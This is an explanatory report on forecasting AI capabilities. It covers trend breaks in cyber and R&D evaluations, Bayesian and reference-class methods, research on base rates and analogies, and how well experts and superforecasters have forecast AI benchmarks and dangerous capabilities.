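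Suppose the predecessor failed ten times and the forecaster began with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. Wallmann's formula then gives an eleventh attempt a 1/12, or about 8%, chance of success. That is a fair estimate for the same model, but more attempts by one model provide no information about how much the next one will improve.

When a test requires many steps, a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If an attack has 30 steps and each works 85% of the time, the whole attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real attackers can retry some steps, but it fits Irregular's results. GPT-6 Astra gained about twice as many points on multi-stage scenarios as on short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws.

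The Astra models also show signs of a new kind of ability. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may also have helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain the difference between the models.

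Forecasters can learn more from how far a failed attempt got than from the fact that it failed. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt at The Last Ones before Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. Mythos Preview's average number of steps was only slightly above the trend. A forecaster who tracked steps would have expected a completed attack soon, even though it would have looked like a sudden breakthrough in a count of completed attacks.

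### METR's estimate for Anthropic

New evidence of a break in the general trend appeared in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

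Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the general index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Over a six-month forecast, those two rates would produce about 8 and 18 months of progress at the old pace.

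The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, so the narrow class shows a larger acceleration than the broad one. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. For Anthropic's next model, a figure between 1.4 and 1.9 is reasonable. For another developer's model, 1.4 is the better starting point, although that estimate includes Anthropic's results.

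The cause of the speed-up affects how long it should last. One unusually large increase in a developer's computing power produces a jump, after which the old pace may return. A speed-up that comes from AI helping with the research should continue, and may grow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. This evidence favours treating the speed-up as a new slope rather than a one-off jump.

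Outsiders can't check much of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The period since October 2025 also includes Mythos Preview, so a forecaster who has already raised her trend because of that model should not count METR's estimate as entirely separate evidence.

Breaks can also go unrecognised for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

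### A procedure for a surprising model

When a new model scores far above the trend, the forecaster should first check the measurement. This would have cleared up much of the public argument about Mythos Preview. Some people thought it was no better than GPT-5.5 because they looked at results from an early checkpoint, or at benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. The forecaster should confirm which version the testers used, with what budget and safeguards, and whether the score counts steps or whole attacks, and if possible rerun the previous model under the same conditions.

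If the result is still surprising after these checks, at least three explanations remain. The model may be an ordinary one that scored well by chance, and the next should fall back to the old line. Progress may have jumped once and will continue from a higher level at the old pace. Or the slope may have changed, and the gap above the old line will keep growing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists a fluke, one company catching up with its rivals, and a single large increase in compute as alternatives to a lasting acceleration. Either the catch-up or the compute increase would look like a one-off jump.

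The forecaster can base her starting weights on how often breaks have happened before. Epoch AI's general index has had 18 record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 and one well-established break, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 in 18 that any given record marks a break. Progress on a single skill can also change pace on its own, so she might raise this to 20% and split it equally between a jump and a new slope.

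Suppose a model is 1.5 doublings above the trend, about what a 7-month lead would mean for AISI's horizons. (The remaining figures are invented.) Record-setting models normally scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and a break would add a shift with a standard deviation of 1.5. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 18% for ordinary luck, 41% for a jump and 41% for a new slope. If the normal scatter is a full doubling instead, the probability of luck rises to 77%, and the other two fall to 12% each. She should therefore estimate the usual scatter from earlier models before judging how likely a break is.

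A single high score can't show whether the trend has jumped once or become steeper, because either would produce it. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next model. Suppose the trend gives a horizon of 10 hours when the surprising model appears. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, it will give about 24 hours six months later. If there was a jump, the forecast for that date would be about 62 hours. If a steeper trend began six months before the surprising model, the forecast would be about 157 hours. Both of these figures are shrunk slightly toward the original trend, since part of the model's lead may be luck. A weighted average of the three forecasts, calculated in doublings, is about 77 hours, but the forecaster should also report them separately because they are so far apart.

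When the next model arrives six months later, she updates the weights by the same rule.

| Next model's distance above the old trend | Ordinary luck | One-off jump | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| 0.2 doublings | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 1.4 doublings | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| 2.7 doublings | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The sooner a model follows an unusual one, the less it helps distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview and described it as only modestly better on cyber tests. That fits a jump slightly better than a faster trend, but over two months the predictions of the two explanations differ by less than half a doubling, which is within the normal scatter. Mythos 5 is also closely related to Mythos Preview and probably shares whatever made it unusual, so the next model from a different developer is a better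 test of whether the whole field has sped up.

The Astra models are more informative because they came later and from a different developer. Their success on Zero Energy is hard to convert into doublings, since no earlier model had scored above zero there. Even so, that success, the tenfold growth in software horizons that METR reported, and METR's estimate for Anthropic together make a faster slope more likely in December 2026 than it was in the spring. A forecaster of cyber capability should now give more weight to a new slope than to a one-time jump, but keep some weight on the 4.7-month trend until AISI has enough long tasks to measure horizons again.

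## What forecasting research shows about base rates and analogies

Several numbers in the methods above, such as the 20% starting chance of a break, come from the forecaster's judgment. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, and researchers in politics, business and project planning have tested whether people forecast better from general base rates or from a few similar cases. Almost none of this work concerns AI, but it is the main evidence on how well people combine base rates and similar cases by judgment.

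### Kahneman and Tversky's procedure

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of a case rather than the distribution of outcomes in similar cases, even when those details are scanty and unreliable.

Kahneman once ignored a base rate while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. Green and Armstrong (2004) retell the story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. Each member of the team predicted that their proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced member how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years, and he thought the present team was below average. The project took eight years. The experienced member had known the base rate but hadn't used it in his own forecast. Conversable Economist quotes Kahneman admitting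 that he "idiotically" didn't act on the answer either.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps to correct the error:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average and spread of its outcomes.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1.
5. Move the estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

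Suppose models similar to a new one average 40% on a cyber test, and an engineer who knows the new model well expects 80%. If the correlation is 0.4, the corrected estimate is 40 + 0.4 × 40 = 56%. This is a manual form of shrinkage, with a weight of 0.4 on the engineer's guess and 0.6 on the class average.

The correlation is the right weight only if the guesses are as spread out as the results. Kahneman and Tversky expected this of intuitive guesses, because people tend to predict a result that ranks as high as their impression of the case. For example, an editor who finds only one manuscript in twenty more impressive will predict sales in the top 5%. In general, the best weight is the correlation times the standard deviation of the results, divided by the standard deviation of the guesses. This matters for analogues, because an average of several varies less than single results do. In the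 doublings example with a τ of 1 and a σ of 1.5, the average of three analogues has a correlation of only 0.42 with a new model's result, but its best weight is 0.57. A forecaster who used the correlation as the weight would shrink +2 to +0.84 instead of +1.14.

If an engineer has no record of past guesses, Kahneman and Tversky suggest estimating the correlation by asking how often he could tell which of two cases would do better. If he would be right about a share p of pairs, they use 2p − 1 as a crude approximation, so 70% gives a correlation of 0.4. This is probably too low. If guesses and results follow a joint bell curve, someone who orders 70% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.59, which would raise the forecast from 56% to 64%. But people tend to remember their successes and overestimate p.

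A moderately good guess narrows the range of likely results only slightly. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range for the class is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.92 when ρ is 0.4. If 90% of similar models scored between 5% and 75%, the range for the new one would run from about 24% to 88%. People relying on their own judgment usually give much narrower ranges. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people set ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the truth typically falls outside them more than a quarter of the time.

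They had tried the procedure and found it feasible, but nobody had evaluated it systematically. They also gave no rule for choosing the reference class. For a new book, they thought all hardcover novels might be too varied a class and the author's own books too few to show the full range of sales, so they suggested books on the same topic as a compromise.

### Training people to use comparison classes

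The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested training that included this advice. The team competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers chose among 100 to 150 questions and put probabilities on events such as a Russian missile test. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to the training, which took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

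The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible.

| Year | Training | Forecasters (untrained, trained) | Brier score (untrained, trained) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability, including comparison classes | 152, 119 | 0.42, 0.38 | 10% |
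| 1 | Scenarios | 152, 113 | 0.42, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 194, 205 | 0.39, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Expanded, with political reasoning | 116, 97 | 0.34, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Much the same as year 3 | 131, 102 | 0.38, 0.35 | 7% |

Mellers et al. (2014) found that training improved forecasters' calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, so the improvement in resolution means that trained forecasters did more than hedge.

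The training probably caused the gain, because forecasters were randomly assigned to it. However, the analysis covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. Returning forecasters also kept their original assignment, so the four years are not separate experiments. Among newcomers alone, the gains in the last three years were 10%, 3% and 7%, none statistically significant in these smaller groups.

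The experiment doesn't show that comparison classes were responsible for the improvement. In the first year, the scenario training taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Its listed principles didn't include comparison classes, yet it worked just as well as the training that did include them. From the second year on, everyone in the trained group learned both kinds of lesson together. Chang and colleagues say future research should test the principles separately.

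### What forecasters' written reasons show

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. The 580 explanations with the comparison classes box ticked had a standardized Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked (lower is better). Chang and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the question, but not for the possibility that better forecasters are more likely to think of comparison classes. Such figures can be misleading. For example, explanations that cited a post-mortem of past forecasts scored 1.04, by far the worst, probably because people write post-mortems after they have been wrong.

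People also report their own reasoning unreliably. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, therefore trained a program to estimate from the text whether an explanation used a comparison class. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. They applied it to two sets of forecasts:

- Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, who gave 27,507 forecasts with reasons, the average comparison-class score had a correlation of 0.18 with accuracy.
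- In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, covering 69,263 forecasts.

These correlations account for about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy. Part of the link may reflect effort, since people who wrote more also scored higher on comparison classes. But length alone predicted accuracy less well than the comparison-class score did in both sets. After adjusting for length, training raised the comparison-class score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

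The project told one group of forecasters that it would judge them by how well their explanations followed the training guidelines, not by their accuracy. This came closer to testing whether citing comparison classes makes people more accurate. These forecasters wrote about 21 more words per explanation and mentioned comparison classes slightly more often. Their accuracy improved by 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the 0.09 gain from training. Getting people to write about base rates therefore seems to help only a little, although the guidelines also covered nine other principles.

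None of this shows whether a broad class is better than a narrow one. The program looked for words such as "year", "past" and "average", which people use when describing classes of any size. Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who was asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019 and pointed out that its last known launch of that kind was in 2017. They count this as taking the outside view, but the class is a single country's recent record, which would be narrow in AI forecasting.

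### Tetlock's advice to start outside

Tetlock advises forecasters to start with the outside view and then adjust for the details of the case. In the paper with Karvetski and others, he accepts that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes give a better forecast than a reference class that lumps unlike cases together, but he expects people who use the outside view to do better over many questions.

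The order matters because people tend to stay too close to the first number they consider, an effect psychologists call anchoring. It would not matter to someone who calculated a weighted average. In the cyber example, the corrected estimate was 56%. A forecaster who makes only half the necessary adjustment will reach 48% when starting from the class average of 40%, which is 8 points too low, and 68% when starting from the engineer's 80%, which is 12 points too high.

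Starting from the class average is better here because it deserves more than half the weight, but the advice fails when the details of the case deserve more. In the doublings example, the best estimate is +1.14. A forecaster who starts from the trend and adjusts only halfway to that estimate reaches +0.57, while one who starts from the analogues' +2 reaches +1.57, which is closer. Writing down both starting estimates and calculating their weighted average avoids the problem.

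The Good Judgment Project tested a package of lessons that included comparison classes. Tetlock's central advice, to start with the outside view and then adjust, is a reasonable reading of the evidence on anchoring and base-rate neglect. But in this experiment, Chang and colleagues did not compare forecasters who started with the outside view with those who started with the inside view, or measure how far forecasters should adjust.

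### Analogies in conflicts

Green and Armstrong tested narrow evidence more directly. They gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, with three to six possible outcomes for each. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. Some experts picked an outcome. Others listed similar cases they knew, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

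| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| One analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and the longer questionnaire got fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been more knowledgeable or more motivated. With only eight conflicts, the exact size of the gain is also uncertain.

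The results seem mixed on whether the similarity of analogies matters more than their number. Experts with two or more analogies did much better than experts with one, but averaging can't explain the gain, because the rule used each expert's closest analogy and turned to the others only to break ties. A longer list is more likely to include a close match, and people who can think of several cases may also know the subject better. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of using all 210 analogies instead of each expert's closest one, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. That favors similarity, but a difference of six or seven percentage points is small for eight conflicts.

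The experts also gave their own forecasts after listing their analogies, and these were 42% accurate. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the forecast was right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Specialists with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

A single analogue can be especially misleading when it is too recent for problems to have appeared. Green and Armstrong describe how US officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after looking at Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Similarly, a few months without harm from a new AI model is weak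 evidence about the safety of its successor.

### Weighting cases by similarity

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) compared ways of choosing and combining analogies in business. In a study of private-equity investments, using a reference class of analogies gave better results than using a few the decision maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, a method that accounted for similarity between cases produced better forecasts than regression models.

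The first result is a reason to distrust familiar examples more than narrow classes, because the cases that come to mind most easily may not be the most similar. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue, and had never used more than two. It also describes an exercise in which a private-equity team expected a return of about 50% on an investment, more than double the return on the most similar investments. It doesn't give the eventual return, so the exercise doesn't show whether the team's forecast or the comparison was more accurate.

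Weighting by similarity lets a forecaster use every case without treating them all alike. In its simplest form, each past result y gets a weight s for its similarity to the new case:

forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

The developer's three cyber analogues average 70%, and the trend for the forty general models gives 50%. If each analogue gets a weight of 1 and each general model a weight of 0.1, the groups have total weights of 3 and 4, and the forecast is 59%. If each general model gets 0.02 instead, the forecast is 66%, which is above the developer's 65% threshold. Forty loosely similar cases can outweigh three close ones even when each has a low weight. The forecaster therefore needs evidence about how quickly relevance falls as similarity decreases, which is much the same problem as estimating τ.

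With enough data, a forecaster can find the best number of comparison cases by trying different numbers. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* predicts a company's earnings from companies with similar recent earnings. In data from 1979 to 1995, the error was lowest with 90 matches per company and two years of earnings history, among histories of one to five years. But stock-market records cover so many companies that all 90 can be close matches. There have been perhaps forty frontier AI models, so a class of 90 would have to include models that barely resemble the new one.

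### Reference classes for projects

Project planners adopted Kahneman and Tversky's idea most fully. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) says the American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, after research on inaccurate demand forecasts for public works.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two other methods. These were Monte Carlo simulation, which combines many random draws for the parts of a plan, and earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. Planners can therefore do better by looking at similar finished projects than by modelling their own in detail.

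This doesn't settle how similar the finished projects should be. Later research on 52 real projects found the same trade-off that Venn described. Matching projects on more properties made the forecasts more accurate, but also shrank the classes and made the results less reliable.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that planners can compare development projects with very different total costs by looking at the percentage by which each exceeded its budget. An AI forecaster can partly copy this method by measuring a model's horizon in doublings above or below the trend. The forecaster can then compare a cyber result from 2025 with a programming result from 2026, even though the raw horizons are very different.

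### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies mostly involved processes that change slowly and produce many known outcomes. Karvetski and colleagues analysed Good Judgment data on 481 questions. In their 2019 tournament, only 15 of 399 questions were about technology. Their two examples, about a nuclear accident and a telecoms merger, are not much like asking whether the next model will be able to do something no model has done before.

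When progress is fast, the class average goes out of date. Suppose the 40% in the cyber example describes models released a year ago, and typical new models now score 60%. The same procedure then gives 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68% instead of 56%, which changes the developer's decision. An AI forecaster should shrink estimates toward the trend's value on the new model's release date, not toward a plain average of past scores.

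AI forecasters may also tend to err in a different direction from project planners. Planners consistently underestimate time and cost, so almost any accurate record of past projects shifts their forecasts in the right direction. A broad AI trend can shift a forecast away from the true result, as it did on Cybench, where the forecast was 16 points too low.

Detailed knowledge may also be worth more in some fields than in others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers deliberately chose variables that rarely change, so this result only weakly supports trusting specialists on fast-moving AI capabilities.

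The biggest obstacle is the shortage of feedback. Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters' temperature ranges were almost perfectly calibrated, and attributed this to forecasters facing similar situations repeatedly and soon learning the outcome. Someone forecasting dangerous capabilities gets a few results a year, on tests that keep changing. People who know less are also more overconfident. When people set 98% ranges for the distance between London and Tel Aviv, the true value fell outside 15% of the ranges, compared with 28% for the almost equal distance between New Delhi and Peking, which they knew less about.

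That also makes the fourth step of the procedure hard to carry out. If an engineer's last ten guesses had a correlation of 0.4 with the results, the standard error of that correlation would be about 0.28. Moving the correlation by one standard error in either direction changes the 56% forecast to 45% or 67%. With fifty past guesses the standard error would be about 0.12, so it is worth recording a guess for every test a developer runs, including the harmless ones.

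## How superforecasters and experts did on AI capabilities

Since 2019, several groups have asked experts or superforecasters to forecast AI progress and compared the forecasts with what happened. The experts worked in AI, biology or other fields, and the superforecasters were people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Both experts and superforecasters usually underestimated progress on benchmarks. Their record on dangerous capabilities and real-world effects is more mixed, and in one trial of laboratory work they expected far too much from AI.

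### Benchmark forecasts before 2025

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions with clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall bias, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Someone who wanted to correct the next benchmark forecast for past errors would have needed to look at the benchmark questions separately, since the full set showed no bias to correct.

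The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, were at the far upper end of what both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

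Experts haven't always been too cautious. In one survey, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges that, six years later, their forecasts were about right overall.

The best-known comparison comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions.

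| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and the results would favor the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so one surprise could have caused all four misses. The results are therefore closer to one question's worth of evidence that AI experts forecast AI better.

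### Why simple rules beat most people

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two mechanical rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

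The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose each of 20 independent possible disasters has a 5% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 5% each time has an expected squared error of 0.0475, slightly better than the 0.05 from always forecasting zero. But there is a 36% chance that none of the disasters will happen, in which case the always-zero rule has no error. On a short list of rare events, the rule can therefore score better than a forecaster who judged every risk correctly.

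The participants also expected too much change in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 and the median expert 0.60.

The institute's comparison pools all 38 questions. On the four AI questions alone, the no-change rule would almost certainly have done badly, because all four concerned abilities that improved a great deal. The trend rule is harder to judge, because forecasters could have extended past scores on the three benchmarks but had no record of AI winning olympiad medals to work from. A survey about 2025 allows a better test of both rules.

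### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of that year. Most of the 421 respondents followed the site's posts or newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey included OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results.

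| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores.

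On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. The no-change rule, which individuals couldn't beat in the 2022 tournament, would have been off by 40 points, or by 30 if it had used o3's scores.

However, people did not clearly beat trends. The statistical forecasts described earlier, which were based on release date, were 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, close to the survey's medians of 88% and 62%. The survey did much better on RE-Bench, where the statistical forecast was 0.73, but that forecast assumed weak elicitation.

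The Cybench miss is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI saw two main reasons for the error. Some described the benchmark as hard instead of extending its past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cyber scores because they would attract scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would report as well as what their models could do, which shows why a question needs to specify who runs the test.

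The FrontierMath forecast's excellent accuracy was partly luck. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. Respondents who saw o3's score apparently gave it slightly too much weight. That score also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final result, gave o3 at most 18.7%.

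Over a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing each result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is much closer to 80% than people usually get. But for Cybench only 70% did, and every respondent was judged on the same five results, so this is weak evidence that their ranges would contain the results as often in another year.

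### Time horizons and mathematics in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that has run every month since mid-2025. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The researchers give all participants detailed rules for deciding each outcome, show them past figures where these exist, and tie part of their pay to accuracy. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

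In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The longest measured horizon was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

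The experts' median forecast implies that the 80% horizon would double about every 7 months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings and about 8.4 months remained in the year. That is close to the threefold annual growth seen before 2024. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's more recent results, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of the year. The median forecast therefore looks much closer to the long-run growth rate than to the recent one, although some experts may have used the recent rate and expected a slowdown.

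The writer Benjamin Todd, who belongs to the panel, did forecast 6 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored this and other forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were often too low as well:

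- On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's median expert had expected only 75% by 2030.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast. The best score reached 53% a year before that date.

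Todd says these errors arose because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth seen since 2024 would last. Todd therefore often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Averaging over several starting dates, the default suggested earlier for an uncertain break, carries the same risk. It limits the error if the new trend turns out to be temporary, but makes the forecast less accurate if the trend lasts. We can't tell from one episode how often each happens.

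The other reason was that Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in six months, adding another 10 points every six months gives 40% a year later, while equal steps on the logit scale give 56%. A person who faithfully extends a trend in percentage points can therefore still be much too low.

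Forecasters were even further off on original mathematics. The median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because of an expected gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas, but in mathematics that gap turned out to be small.

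### Dangerous capabilities

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion.)

An event with a 30% chance happens fairly often, so this forecast alone is weak evidence of a mistake. If all three probabilities had been right and the events independent, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time. The respondents' written reasons are more informative. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model counted as high-risk if it could help an expert create a new kind of threat, or give someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that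 models were unlikely to devise new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but wrong about how much models could help people with basic training, and that help was enough to meet the definition.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. Part of the survey concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures knowledge of how to fix problems in virology experiments. The median forecast was that AI would match the best of five teams of expert virologists on the test after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

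This error mattered for the participants' other forecasts. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. Someone who accepted both estimates but expected AI to reach that level only after 2030 would have prepared for only a fifth of the risk implied by the second.

The participants may have misjudged how capable AI already was, as well as how fast it was improving. The researchers tested the teams of virologists and o3 only after collecting the forecasts, so no participant could look up how the two compared. A forecaster in that position needs a current test result more than a better estimate of the growth rate.

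### When models helped less than expected

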